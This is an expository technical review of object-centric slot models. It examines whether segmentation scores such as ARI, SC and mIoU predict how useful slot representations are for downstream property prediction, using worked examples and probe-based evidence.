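# Does unsupervised segmentation quality predict how useful object representations are?

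## What object-centric models learn and why segmentation became their test

Object-centric learning trains machine-learning models to describe a scene as a set of separate vectors, called slots, ideally one for each object. The training images or videos have no labels showing where the objects are, so the model has to work out how to divide the scene by itself. A second model then uses the slots as input, and might identify an object's colour, answer a question about the scene or choose the next move in a game. Tasks like these, which use the representation after it has been trained, are called downstream tasks.

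Most papers in the field rank models by how well they segment images. Each slot accounts for a region of the image, called its mask, and the papers measure how closely the masks match the true outlines of the objects. This ranking assumes that a model that segments a scene correctly will also have useful slots. The assumption is natural, but few papers checked it.

### Slots and their alternatives

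The older way to represent a scene is with a single vector, called a distributed representation. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), one network compresses the image into a vector and a second rebuilds the image from it, and the two are trained together. When the scene contains a single object, the vector can be orderly, with one entry for horizontal position and another for colour, for example. Adding a second object causes a problem. Dittadi (2023), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, gives the example of a robot's arena that has only ever held one cube and now holds two. Either the existing entries change meaning, or the vector needs new entries for the second cube. Since a scene can always contain more objects than the training images did, no fixed-length vector is certain to have enough entries.

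Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019) observed this in practice in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*. When they trained a VAE on scenes with one object, the entries of its latent vector corresponded to separate properties. When they trained the same VAE on scenes with several objects, changing one entry could alter several properties of several objects at once.

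A fixed-region representation has many vectors, each assigned to a place in the image. A Vision Transformer, for example, cuts the image into a grid of square patches and produces a vector for each. The grid is the same for every image, so a large object spreads across many patches and a small one shares its patch with whatever is next to it. Most slots are not tied to a location in the image. The same slot may hold a cube on the left of one image and a sphere on the right of the next, and all slots share the same format.

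Neither a VAE nor a grid comes with object masks, so a segmentation score can rank slot models against each other but cannot show on its own that slots are better than either alternative. Clustering a grid's vectors can produce masks, and these are sometimes better than the masks from slot models. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) reports that simple clusters of patch vectors from DINO, a network trained on unlabelled photographs, matched the objects in two hard synthetic datasets better than two established slot models did.

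### How a slot model works

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced Slot Attention, which is the easiest model to follow from end to end. Several later models build on it.

An encoder, here an ordinary convolutional network, first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small area and its position. The model also draws K starting slots at random from a shared distribution. The designer fixes K beforehand. Locatello and colleagues used seven slots for scenes with at most six objects.

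Next the slots compete for the feature vectors. For feature vector i and slot j the model computes a matching score $M_{ij}$ (a scaled dot product of learned projections of the two) and from it the share of i that goes to j:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}$$

The slots compete because the sum in the denominator runs over them. Each feature vector's attention weights add up to one across the slots, so a slot can gain a region only if other slots lose it. A small recurrent network then updates each slot using the mean of the features, weighted by the slot's attention to them. Training uses three rounds of this process. After the first round, a slot still tends to cover parts of several objects, but by the second, the slots have begun to specialise on single objects.

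The decoder then takes one slot at a time and produces two things from it: an appearance $\mu_j$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m_j$, which gives the slot's weight at every pixel. The model scales the masks so that the weights at each pixel add up to one across the slots. The rebuilt image is the weighted sum

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j \odot \mu_j$$

where $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. Training reduces the squared difference between this image and the original, and there is no other training signal.

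Nothing in that procedure requires the slots to represent objects, and in rare cases Slot Attention settles on vertical stripes instead. An experiment in *MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) suggests part of the reason slots usually settle on objects. Burgess and colleagues gave masks to a seven-slot model instead of letting it learn them. Some models got the true masks of the floor, sky, walls and objects in a rendered room, others got one mask covering the entire image, and a control group got the true masks of a different room. The true masks gave a much lower reconstruction error than the single mask, and the mismatched masks gave the highest error. Burgess and colleagues argue that a network of limited capacity does better when it can apply the same routine to one similar piece after another.

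That pressure is easy to lose. Singh, Deng and Ahn (2021), in *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose*, point out that with a more expressive decoder of this kind, a single slot can describe the whole image, and the division into objects tends to fail. Designers therefore usually keep the decoder weak and accept blurred images. Having too few slots can also prevent the model from separating objects. When Greff and colleagues trained a model with three or five slots on scenes of up to six objects, it learned to put several objects in each slot, and adding slots afterwards did not fix this. On photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, their model mostly found regions of similar colour. Separation into objects is a by-product of training that may not appear, so anyone who trains such a model has to check for it, and the obvious way is to look at the masks.

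### The models that recur

The main slot models differ in how they find objects and in what they rebuild.

- MONet, from Burgess and colleagues, works through the scene in sequence. A recurrent network draws a mask around one part at a time, out of whatever remains unexplained, and a VAE encodes each part.
- IODINE, from Greff and colleagues, starts with a rough guess for every slot and corrects all of them over several rounds, using the errors in the reconstruction.
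- GENESIS also goes part by part. Engelcke, Kosiorek and colleagues (2019), in *GENESIS*, had it learn how the parts of a scene depend on each other, so it can generate new scenes as well.
- SPACE lays a grid over the image and lets each cell place a bounding box around one nearby object, while a few masks cover the background. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *SPACE*, designed it to cope with many objects. Its foreground slots do have an address of sorts, since each belongs to a cell.
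- Slot Attention updates all its slots in parallel, as described above.
- SLATE, from Singh and colleagues, keeps the Slot Attention encoder and replaces the weak decoder with a transformer that predicts the image piece by piece.
- STEVE carries SLATE over to video. Singh, Wu and Ahn (2022), in *Simple Unsupervised Object-Centric Learning for Complex and Naturalistic Videos*, pass the slots on from each frame to the next.
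- DINOSAUR, the model in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, rebuilds DINO's features instead of pixels. These features vary little within an object, and with them slots began to work on real photographs.
- FT-DINOSAUR goes on training the encoder together with the decoder, according to the description by Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*.

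### Two things to want from a slot

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, separate two requirements that other papers often conflate. The first is object embodiment, which means that the representation should contain the object's location and the part of the scene it occupies. For models that learn without labels, this depends essentially on the masks. The second is informativeness, which means that the slot should hold information a downstream model can use. The paper does not require a particular format for this information, such as one entry per property.

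A model can segment objects well but represent them badly, or the reverse. IODINE scored an Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) of 0.77 on Multi-dSprites, a dataset of flat coloured shapes, where MONet scored 0.90. An ARI of 1 means that two groupings of the pixels are identical, and about 0 means chance. Greff and colleagues attribute IODINE's lower score largely to its trouble with sharp boundaries. A slot with a fuzzy edge may still hold the right colour and position, in which case the fuzziness would do little harm to a downstream model's performance. It is just as conceivable that a model could outline a red cube crisply but produce a vector in which the redness is so entangled with other properties that a simple model cannot extract it.

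The mask and the slot sometimes come from different parts of the model. In MONet, the network that draws the masks is separate from the VAE that produces the vectors, although one term of the training loss pushes the VAE to reproduce the masks too. The decoder in SLATE and STEVE produces no masks, so Singh and colleagues scored the encoder's attention weights instead, and noted that decoder masks generally score better. For one version of DINOSAUR, *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* used the better-performing of two sets of attention weights. The same slots can therefore get different segmentation scores, depending on which part of the model the mask is taken from.

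### Why the masks became the test

Segmentation became the test in good part because it is convenient. Most of these models produce masks anyway, so scoring them requires no further training. Burgess and colleagues call true masks very difficult to acquire for most datasets, but the field developed on synthetic scenes, where the program that draws the picture can also record which object each pixel belongs to. A downstream test requires more decisions. Researchers have to pick a task, choose the size of the model that takes the slots as input, and work out which slot goes with which object, and two teams that decide differently cannot compare their numbers.

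Segmentation scores could be compared across papers, which gave researchers a reason to keep reporting the same measure. Greff and colleagues computed the ARI over foreground pixels. Engelcke and colleagues explicitly followed them, and Locatello and colleagues used the same measure to compare their results with published ones. In that comparison, three models scored about the same on CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids: 0.99 for Slot Attention, 0.99 for IODINE and 0.96 for MONet.

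*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) describes finding object masks as the task most often used to test object-centric models, and it puts its own preliminary test of the representations in an appendix. Segmentation has even become part of how the field is defined. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) describes the aim as models that "autonomously segment a visual scene" into slots.

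Some papers did test usefulness. Engelcke and colleagues used GENESIS to predict whether a tower of blocks would stand. To examine the format and usability of the information in IODINE's slots, Greff and colleagues trained a linear probe, a one-layer model, to read object properties from the finished slots. The probe was highly accurate. A similar probe on a VAE's single vector did worse, and they concluded that the VAE held the information in a much less usable form. But these were separate checks on separate models. In 2025, Rubinstein and colleagues credited a number of papers with real downstream tests but still found that the field measured much of its progress by object discovery, with little evidence for the gains in efficiency and generalisation that had motivated the work.

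### Why usefulness was supposed to follow

As Dittadi and colleagues fairly describe it, researchers measured segmentation and hoped the representation would be useful for other things. The most direct argument for this hope was that if the decoder can reconstruct an object from one slot, the slot must contain the object's shape, colour and position. The argument is sound, but it establishes only that the information is present, not how easily another model can extract it. The VAE in Greff and colleagues' comparison is a warning that such information can be hard to extract.

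A second argument is that what a downstream model learns from one slot can be reused on others. Because all slots share one format, a model that has learned to read colour from one slot can read it from any of them, and an extra object in the scene just adds a slot. Burgess and colleagues expected better data efficiency and transfer for this reason, and Lin and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning agents might need fewer samples. This argument does depend on segmentation, because a downstream model can't reliably read an object's properties from a slot that holds half of one object and a third of another. It gives much less reason to expect very good masks to be more useful than good ones.

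People also argued by analogy. Programs that receive a list of objects from a simulator or game engine have done well at physical prediction and at games, and Dittadi (2023) cites evidence from psychology that humans perceive the world as objects from an early age. These analogies suggest that a correct description of objects helps, but they are weak evidence that, of two imperfect learned descriptions, the one with better outlines will help more.

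### The question

Suppose one freezes the encoders of a collection of trained models, scores each model's segmentation, and then trains the same kind of downstream model on each set of slots and scores its performance on a task. Do the models with higher segmentation scores tend to do better, and on which tasks? If someone raised a model's segmentation score and left everything else alone, would its downstream performance improve? The answers also bear on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world has concepts which a wide range of learners will come to use, because objects are an obvious candidate for such concepts.

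The hardest part is showing that better masks cause more useful representations, because almost any change that improves the masks also changes something else. IODINE's decoder copies the slot to every position in the image and attaches coordinates. When Greff and colleagues replaced it with a more conventional decoder, ARI on CLEVR6 fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The linear probe also got worse, and for shape and size it did no better than on the VAE. The poorer masks may have made the slots less useful. But the original decoder also encourages each slot to represent position separately from colour and texture, which would make properties easier to read regardless of the masks. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and neither can a correlation across models with different decoders, features and training data. Such a correlation would still help someone choose among existing models,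 but a researcher could not use it to decide whether to work on better masks.

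## How segmentation quality, usefulness and the link between them are measured

Researchers can measure mask quality, slot usefulness and the link between them in several ways, and the choice can change the answer. Two common mask scores can rank the same models quite differently, and the correlation across all models can be positive even when the correlation within every type of model is negative.

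### The Adjusted Rand Index

Slots have no fixed order, so the ARI compares how the model and the annotation group pairs of pixels, rather than checking whether slot 3 holds object 3. The model and the annotation agree on a pair if both put the two pixels in the same group or both put them in different groups. The plain Rand Index is the share of pairs on which they agree.

The plain version is too generous. Take an image with two objects, A and B, of four pixels each. The eight pixels form 28 pairs. A model that puts all eight in one slot has separated nothing, yet it agrees with the annotation on the 12 pairs that lie inside an object, for a Rand Index of 0.43. The ARI corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from a random grouping with the same group sizes:

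$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i \binom{a_i}{2} + \sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}\right] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of pixels that object i shares with slot j, $a_i$ is the size of object i, $b_j$ is the size of slot j, and n is the total number of pixels. $\binom{x}{2}$ is $x(x-1)/2$, the number of pairs among x pixels.

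Suppose a model recovers A whole and splits B evenly over two slots. The overlaps are 4, 2 and 2 pixels, so 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 pairs are together in both groupings. The objects contain 6 + 6 = 12 pairs and the slots contain 8. Chance agreement E is 12 × 8 / 28, or about 3.43, and

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{8 - 3.43}{10 - 3.43} \approx 0.70$$

Putting both objects in the single slot gives an ARI of exactly 0, while splitting both objects in half, over four slots in all, gives 0.36. In this small image, then, merging lowers ARI more than splitting does. That seems right for downstream use, because a slot with half a red cube still shows the cube's colour, whereas a predictor that gives one answer per slot cannot describe two objects from one slot.

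Counting pairs also gives large objects more weight. A 4-pixel object contains 6 pairs and a 40-pixel object contains 780, so a model can miss most of the small objects in a scene and still get a high ARI.

### Which pixels count

The foreground-only ARI that Greff and colleagues used is called FG-ARI, though some papers just call it ARI. Dittadi and colleagues state in their appendix that they compute ARI using only the true masks of foreground objects, so every ARI in their paper is an FG-ARI.

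Because FG-ARI leaves out the background, it does not penalize a slot that spills past its object into the background. It can also be a perfect 1 when the model has failed to pick out an object. For example, if an image contains objects A and B, and A has its own slot while B shares one with the whole background, FG-ARI is still 1 because A and B are in different slots. *The Background Also Matters* (2023) introduced all-ARI to fix this by treating the background as one more group. The drawback is that the background is usually the largest region and so contributes the most pairs.

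Most other scores start from intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. IoU falls when a slot misses part of an object and also when it spills over. Segmentation covering (SC) finds the slot with the highest IoU for each object and averages these values, weighted by the size of the object. Its unweighted mean (mSC) counts every object equally. For M objects with true masks $R_i$ and predicted masks $S_j$,

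$$\text{SC} = \frac{\sum_i |R_i| \max_j \text{IoU}(R_i, S_j)}{\sum_i |R_i|}, \qquad \text{mSC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \max_j \text{IoU}(R_i, S_j)$$

where $|R_i|$ is the number of pixels in the mask. If a model recovers a 90-pixel object perfectly and a 10-pixel object with an IoU of only 0.2, SC is 0.92 and mSC is 0.60.

Mean best overlap (mBO), common in work on photographs, is calculated the same way as mSC. It has an object version and a class version. In the class version, all the sheep in a photograph form a single mask, so a slot that covers three sheep scores well there but badly in the object version.

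SC, mSC and mBO let one slot be the best match for several objects. *ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) adopts a version of mean intersection over union (mIoU) that instead pairs each object with a different slot, choosing the pairing with the largest total overlap, and averages the IoU over all the objects and the background. Other papers compute mIoU differently. The survey *Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2024) warns that including the background can have a large effect on the result.

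The table below gives these scores for objects A and B, now on a background of eight pixels. SC and mSC are equal here because the objects are the same size.

| What the model does | FG-ARI | all-ARI | SC and mSC | mIoU with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits B evenly over two slots | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Puts A and B in one slot | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leaves B in the background's slot | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
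| Adds half the background to each object's slot | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

FG-ARI and all-ARI rank these four errors in nearly opposite orders. A model that merges A and B, the only two objects in the scene, still gets an all-ARI of 0.73 because it segments the background correctly. Excluding the background from mIoU would lower the score for merging A and B from 0.50 to 0.25 and raise the score in the last row from 0.33 to 0.50.

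In the worked example, splitting B lowered ARI by 0.30. Engelcke and colleagues nevertheless proposed the covering scores on the grounds that ARI does not penalise a model for splitting an object, and Dittadi and colleagues repeat this claim. Engelcke and colleagues illustrate it with an image of a block tower on which MONet had an ARI of 0.89 and an SC of 0.47, while GENESIS had 0.83 on both and clearly better masks. They say that MONet had merged objects with background in that image. FG-ARI does not penalise that error, so merging explains MONet's high ARI and low SC better than splitting does.

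### How far the scores disagree in practice

The same error has a large effect on published rankings. Karazija and colleagues tested ten models on CLEVR, the simple rendered solids, and on ClevrTex, their own version with textured objects and backgrounds. On CLEVR, Slot Attention had the highest FG-ARI, 95.9 out of 100, but an mIoU of only 36.6. SPAIR, which keeps objects compact by placing boxes around them, had an FG-ARI of 77.1 and the highest mIoU, 66.0. Karazija and colleagues attribute this to the way models that assign every pixel separately tend to include nearby pieces of background in an object's slot.

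Dittadi and colleagues found the same thing when they trained four slot models on five datasets. On three of the datasets, Slot Attention had a high ARI but much lower covering scores (SC and mSC), because it spread the background over many slots. Across models and training runs, SC correlated significantly with ARI on only two datasets, and mSC on three.

Scoring by object instead of by pixel can also change how models rank. *xMOD* (2025), a paper on finding objects in driving scenes, points out that FG-ARI and all-ARI both favour large objects, and adds F1@50, a score from object detection. F1@50 counts an object as found if a predicted mask reaches an IoU of 0.5 with it, and penalises predicted masks that match no object. On one dataset, the model DIOD scored higher than the image-only version of xMOD on all-ARI (66.1 to 64.7) but lower on F1@50 (30.6 to 35.5).

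The strictest segmentation score may not be the best predictor of usefulness. A mask can contain errors without making the slot less useful, as with IODINE's fuzzy edges. Dittadi and colleagues argued that Slot Attention's tendency to spread the background across slots should do little harm downstream. If they are right, FG-ARI may predict usefulness better than mIoU because it ignores this error. Any claim about whether segmentation quality predicts usefulness therefore has to specify which score was used.

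### Reading properties from the slots

Usefulness depends on the task. Later studies measure it by reward in a game or by the share of questions answered correctly, and some score the mask and the answer together. Property prediction is the simplest test, and Dittadi and colleagues' procedure is a good example. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues, 2024) adopts their set-up.

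The researchers first freeze the encoder so that the test cannot change the slots. They then train a small predictor, or probe, that takes one slot $z_k$ and predicts all the properties of one object, $\hat{y}_k = f(z_k)$. They use the same probe for every slot. Dittadi and colleagues trained each probe on 10,000 images and tested it on 2,000 others.

The difficulty is that nobody has told the probe which object a slot holds. For every image, the researchers therefore work out how wrong each slot's guess would be for each object. The loss adds up a cross-entropy term for categories such as colour, which is low when the probe gives the right category a high probability, and a squared error for numbers such as position. With two objects and three slots, the losses might look like this:

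| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.9 | **1.0** | 3.1 |
| Red cylinder | **1.1** | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Giving the cube its best slot would leave the cylinder with slot 2, for a total loss of 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.3. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total loss, instead matches the cube to slot 2 and the cylinder to slot 1, for a total of 2.1. Slot 3, which presumably holds the background, stays unmatched. Training then reduces the loss for the matched pairs, and the test uses the same kind of matching.

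This method is called loss matching. The alternative, mask matching, pairs slots with objects by how similar their masks are. If slot 1's mask lay over the cube and slot 2's over the cylinder, mask matching would choose the pairing with a loss of 3.3.

The two methods have opposite biases. Loss matching always picks the pairing with the lowest probe loss, so a probe can score well by chance. This is more likely when a model has more slots. In Dittadi and colleagues' study, SPACE has 69 slots on CLEVR and the other three models have seven each. When Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues treated each patch of a fixed-region representation as a slot, DINOv2, a large pretrained network, had 256 candidates per image. Mask matching avoids this problem, but it makes the measure of usefulness depend on the masks. A model with poor masks will get bad pairings and hence bad property scores, even if its slots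 contain all the information the probe needs. Some of the correlation between segmentation and usefulness then comes from the matching method itself, and Dittadi and colleagues did tend to find stronger correlations with mask matching. Loss matching is therefore the safer choice for this question, and their main results use it.

Once the pairs are fixed, the researchers report accuracy for categories and R² for numbers:

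$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where y is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. Accuracy has no such fixed floor. CLEVR has eight colours and two sizes, so blind guessing gets about one colour in eight right but about half the sizes, and an accuracy of 0.6 would be respectable for colour and poor for size.

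A distributed representation has no slots to feed to the probe one at a time, so Dittadi and colleagues gave the probe a VAE's whole vector and had it output the properties of all the objects together. They then matched these outputs to the true objects as before. Such a probe can score fairly well without using any information from the image. If it always predicts one red, one blue and one green object, the matching will pair each prediction with whichever object it fits. They therefore calculated the score of the best constant prediction for each type of representation. The fair comparison is between the gains over these baselines. On several properties where VAEs seemed to do well, much of their score came from their higher baseline.

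### Why the size of the probe matters

A poor probe result can mean that the slot lacks the information or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Suppose a slot stores an object's colour in two numbers, which have the same sign if the object is red and opposite signs if it is blue. The two numbers fully determine the colour, but a linear probe can only use a weighted sum of them, and no choice of weights gets every object right. A probe with one hidden layer can learn the rule easily.

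Comparing probes of different sizes helps to tell these cases apart. Dittadi and colleagues used a linear probe and networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 256 units. If the linear probe succeeds, the information is easy to use. If only a larger probe succeeds on the same frozen vectors, the information is present but less accessible. For example, when predicting shape in Tetrominoes, a dataset of Tetris-like pieces, the linear probe did no better than the baseline on a VAE's vector, while probes with one or two hidden layers reached fairly high accuracy. On the slots of Slot Attention, the linear probe already predicted shape perfectly.

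The method also works for harder tasks. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used transformers of 2, 5 and 15 layers to answer questions about images. They compared the patch vectors of DINOv2 with the slots of DINOSAURv2, a version of DINOSAUR built on the same network. On three datasets, the patches did worse than the slots with two layers and almost as well with five.

Failure is harder to interpret, because if even the largest probe fails, the information may be missing, or a still larger probe with more training data might have found it. But a very large probe can compensate for a bad representation, so that good and bad representations get similar scores. The size of the probe should match the intended use. Someone who plans to train a large downstream model on plenty of data has less reason to care how conveniently the slots are organised.

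### Comparing two rankings

With a segmentation score and a usefulness score for each model, most studies summarise the link with Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces the scores with ranks and measures how closely the ranks agree. When there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, -1 that one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 that they have little to do with each other.

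Two mask scores can rank models similarly on one dataset and very differently on another. Karazija and colleagues report average FG-ARI and mIoU for ten models. On CLEVR, the squared differences between the models' ranks on the two scores add up to 110, so Spearman's ρ is 1 - 660/990, or 0.33. The same calculation on ClevrTex gives 0.87.

Rank correlation does not require the link to be linear, but it ignores the size of the differences between models. A gap between ARIs of 0.98 and 0.99 counts as much as a gap between 0.30 and 0.90 if no other model lies in between.

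### How pooling misleads

Studies often put several types of model into one calculation. Suppose a researcher trains three versions each of an older and a newer design:

| Design | ARI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Older | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Older | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Newer | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Newer | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Newer | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The models ranked 1 to 6 by ARI have accuracy ranks of 3, 2, 1, 6, 5 and 4. The squared rank differences add up to 16, so ρ is 1 - 96/210, or +0.54. Within each design, however, the accuracy ranking is the exact reverse of the ARI ranking, so ρ is -1.

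Both numbers are correct. Avoiding models with low ARI helps when choosing among all six, because the newer design has both better segmentation and higher accuracy. But among the three versions of the newer design, the one with the best masks has the lowest accuracy.

For each dataset, Dittadi and colleagues pool four model designs, with ten training runs of each, to calculate their correlations. The runs of a design differ only in their random starting point. We can't tell from a single coefficient whether the correlation reflects differences between designs, differences between runs of one design, or both.

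### Few models, narrow ranges and shared causes

Those 40 runs per dataset also provide less evidence than 40 independent results would. A standard significance test assumes independence, but runs of the same design tend to resemble each other. If the designs differ much more than runs of the same design do, the comparison is effectively among four designs. There are 24 ways to rank four designs, so two unrelated scores would give the same ranking by chance one time in 24. With three designs, this would happen one time in six.

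Comparing only a few models can also make a real link hard to detect. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues calculated rank correlations between mask scores and question-answering performance, but left them out of the paper because most had high p-values, meaning that chance could easily have produced them. They had at most six slot models with masks to compare. With so few models, a high p-value should not count as evidence that there is no link.

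The measured correlation also depends on how widely the segmentation scores vary. On CLEVR, the top three models in Karazija and colleagues' comparison had FG-ARIs of 93.3, 93.8 and 95.9, and the first and last of these varied by two or three points from run to run. The order of such models is partly due to chance, so a study confined to good models will tend to find a weak correlation with downstream performance even if masks do matter. Selecting runs can narrow the range further. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that training STEVE sometimes failed, and they kept only the stable runs with the best reconstruction and segmentation. This is sensible for testing STEVE at its best, but it removes some of the variation that would show whether bad masks hurt downstream performance.

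Including failed models has the opposite effect. A model that puts the whole scene in one slot will have an ARI near 0 and will be bad at predicting the properties of individual objects. A handful of these among otherwise similar models can produce a strong correlation, which shows only that models that fail completely score badly on both measures.

Finally, a shared cause, such as the change of decoder in IODINE, can move both scores together even if the masks make no difference to the probe. A shared cause can also hide or reverse a real link. If a larger encoder made the slots richer but the masks rougher, pooling small and large encoders could give a correlation near zero or negative, even if better masks helped at any given size. Calculating the correlation separately for each design and size removes some of these causes, but each group then has fewer models with more similar scores,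 which makes the estimates much noisier.

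## Segmentation scores and the prediction of object properties

Slot model designs with a higher ARI usually also let a probe predict object properties better. Most of the evidence for this comes from Dittadi and colleagues. Within a single design, the link is much less reliable, and some changes to a model have improved its masks while making object properties harder to predict from its slots.

### Four slot models on five datasets

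Dittadi and colleagues trained MONet, GENESIS, Slot Attention and SPACE on CLEVR, Multi-dSprites, Tetrominoes, Shapestacks (towers of blocks) and Objects Room (rendered rooms with up to three objects). On each dataset, they trained each slot model ten times from different random starting values and, for comparison, two kinds of VAE five times each. Training and evaluating the resulting 200 slot models and 50 VAEs took about 1.44 years of GPU time.

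Objects Room has masks but no property labels, so the probes cover only the other four datasets. On CLEVR, they predict colour, material, shape, size and two position coordinates. On Tetrominoes, they distinguish 19 shapes.

No earlier paper had tested any of the four slot models on all five datasets, and none had tested SPACE on any of them. The researchers therefore had to find workable settings themselves, and for SPACE they trained 100 trial models per dataset. Tuning can affect the correlations, because a badly tuned model is likely to have both poor masks and poor slots.

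In most cases a probe with one hidden layer predicted the properties accurately from the slots. ARI correlated strongly with the probe's performance for every property on every dataset. The two covering scores, SC and mSC, correlated with the probe's performance on only some datasets. Reconstruction error correlated with it significantly on all four datasets, but generally less strongly than ARI did.

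Slot Attention tends to spread the background over many slots. This lowers both SC and mSC and probably explains much of the trouble with them. Dittadi and colleagues take the strong correlation between ARI and property prediction as confirmation that the spreading does little harm to the slots, which is reasonable for scenes with plain backgrounds.

Reconstruction is linked to property prediction on these datasets because most objects have one uniform colour, so a model that rebuilds the image accurately must have stored each object's colour, outline and position somewhere. Models with a lower reconstruction error also tended to have a higher ARI. Dittadi and colleagues recommend choosing models by ARI when true masks are available, and suggest reconstruction error, which needs no annotation, as a fallback.

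The pattern was broadly the same for linear probes and for probes with up to three hidden layers, though the correlation with ARI tended to be stronger for the larger probes. This is somewhat surprising, since a larger probe can make up for a badly organised slot. A possible explanation is that small probes sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the masks. For example, colour and shape could be predicted well from Slot Attention's slots for CLEVR only when the probe had a hidden layer. With a larger probe, the remaining differences depend more on whether each slot contains the right object.

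### Slots compared with a single vector

The VAEs usually did worse than the slot models, though not always by much. Dittadi and colleagues gave each VAE a vector with 64 entries for every slot a slot model would have, so 448 entries on CLEVR. The probes predicted colour and size in CLEVR and colour in Tetrominoes fairly well from these vectors, and clearly better than the best constant guess.

The higher baseline for VAEs accounted for much of their scores for position in three datasets, for scale in Multi-dSprites and for colour in Shapestacks. Using a larger probe often made little difference, but it helped with colour in Shapestacks, where a linear probe did no better than the baseline and a probe with one or two hidden layers was fairly accurate. The VAE vectors therefore seem to contain much of the information, but in a form that is harder to use.

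Dittadi calls this comparison "arguably still not entirely fair", mainly because the task suits slots. A slot probe, unlike a VAE probe, can reuse what it learns about one object on the next. The VAEs' large networks may have helped them, but their decoders had to generate the whole scene at once. Dittadi also notes that VAEs are easier to train than slot models, and leaves open whether VAEs would be good enough with more data and larger networks.

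The comparison provides some evidence for using slots when a task involves questions about individual objects, but no evidence about whether better masks are useful.

### Objects with complex textures

A model can separate the objects in most of these scenes by colour alone. In *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022) tested what happens when it can't. They redrew the images of Multi-dSprites and CLEVR in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, then restored the original plain background so that only the objects had the new texture. They trained MONet and Slot Attention on these images.

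MONet grouped pixels by colour, so one slot might contain the yellow patches of several objects and another their blue patches. Papa and colleagues call this hyper-segmentation. It is worse than ordinary splitting, where an object is spread over two slots but neither slot contains anything else. Slot Attention blurred the textures and sometimes split an object, but it did not mix objects from distant parts of the scene. MONet therefore had a much better reconstruction error than Slot Attention but a much worse ARI, so the association between the two measures that held on plain objects did not hold here.

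The probes predicted properties better from Slot Attention's slots than from MONet's. Across all the models trained on each dataset, ARI correlated strongly with probe performance on every property tested, while reconstruction error correlated much more weakly with it.

The choice of properties helps to explain this. Papa and colleagues tested only properties that the new texture had not changed, which was fair because the old colour labels no longer described the objects. But much of the reconstruction error on these images comes from the brush strokes, and a model can reduce it by copying the strokes more exactly without learning anything more about where an object is. A slot with yellow patches from three objects can help rebuild the image very accurately and still be useless for predicting the shape of any of them. The result shows that reconstruction error is a poor guide to properties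 that have little to do with surface detail. It might well have been a better guide if the probe had been trained to identify the texture.

Papa and colleagues trained MONet 36 more times with different settings, and even the best model still grouped pixels by colour. Giving Slot Attention a much deeper encoder and decoder improved both its ARI and its reconstructions. They attribute the difference to how each model produces its masks. Slot Attention decodes them from the slots, while MONet produces them with a separate network, and in these experiments MONet's slots mostly supplied plain colours.

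This difference could affect the probe directly. MONet can rebuild an object's outline even when the slot doesn't contain it, which Slot Attention cannot do. The probe might therefore have predicted shape poorly from MONet's slots even if the masks had been correct.

### How much the pooled correlations show

Both studies pool runs of different designs, and in the scatter plots of Papa and colleagues MONet and Slot Attention form clearly distinct patterns. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose four designs have ten runs each, as on each dataset in the larger study. Suppose also that every run of the best design beats every run of the second-best on both ARI and accuracy, and so on down the list, but that ARI and accuracy are unrelated among runs of the same design. The average ranks of the designs are then 5.5, 15.5, 25.5 and 35.5, and the expected rank correlation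 is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of all 40 ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{125}{133.25} \approx 0.94$$

With two designs of 20 runs each, it would be 0.75. A pooled correlation can therefore be strong even if ARI does not help in choosing between two runs of the same design.

Failed runs can have a similar effect. Dittadi found that slot models are rather sensitive to their settings and random starting values, and warns that a model may become drastically less useful when training fails and the segmentation is no longer meaningful.

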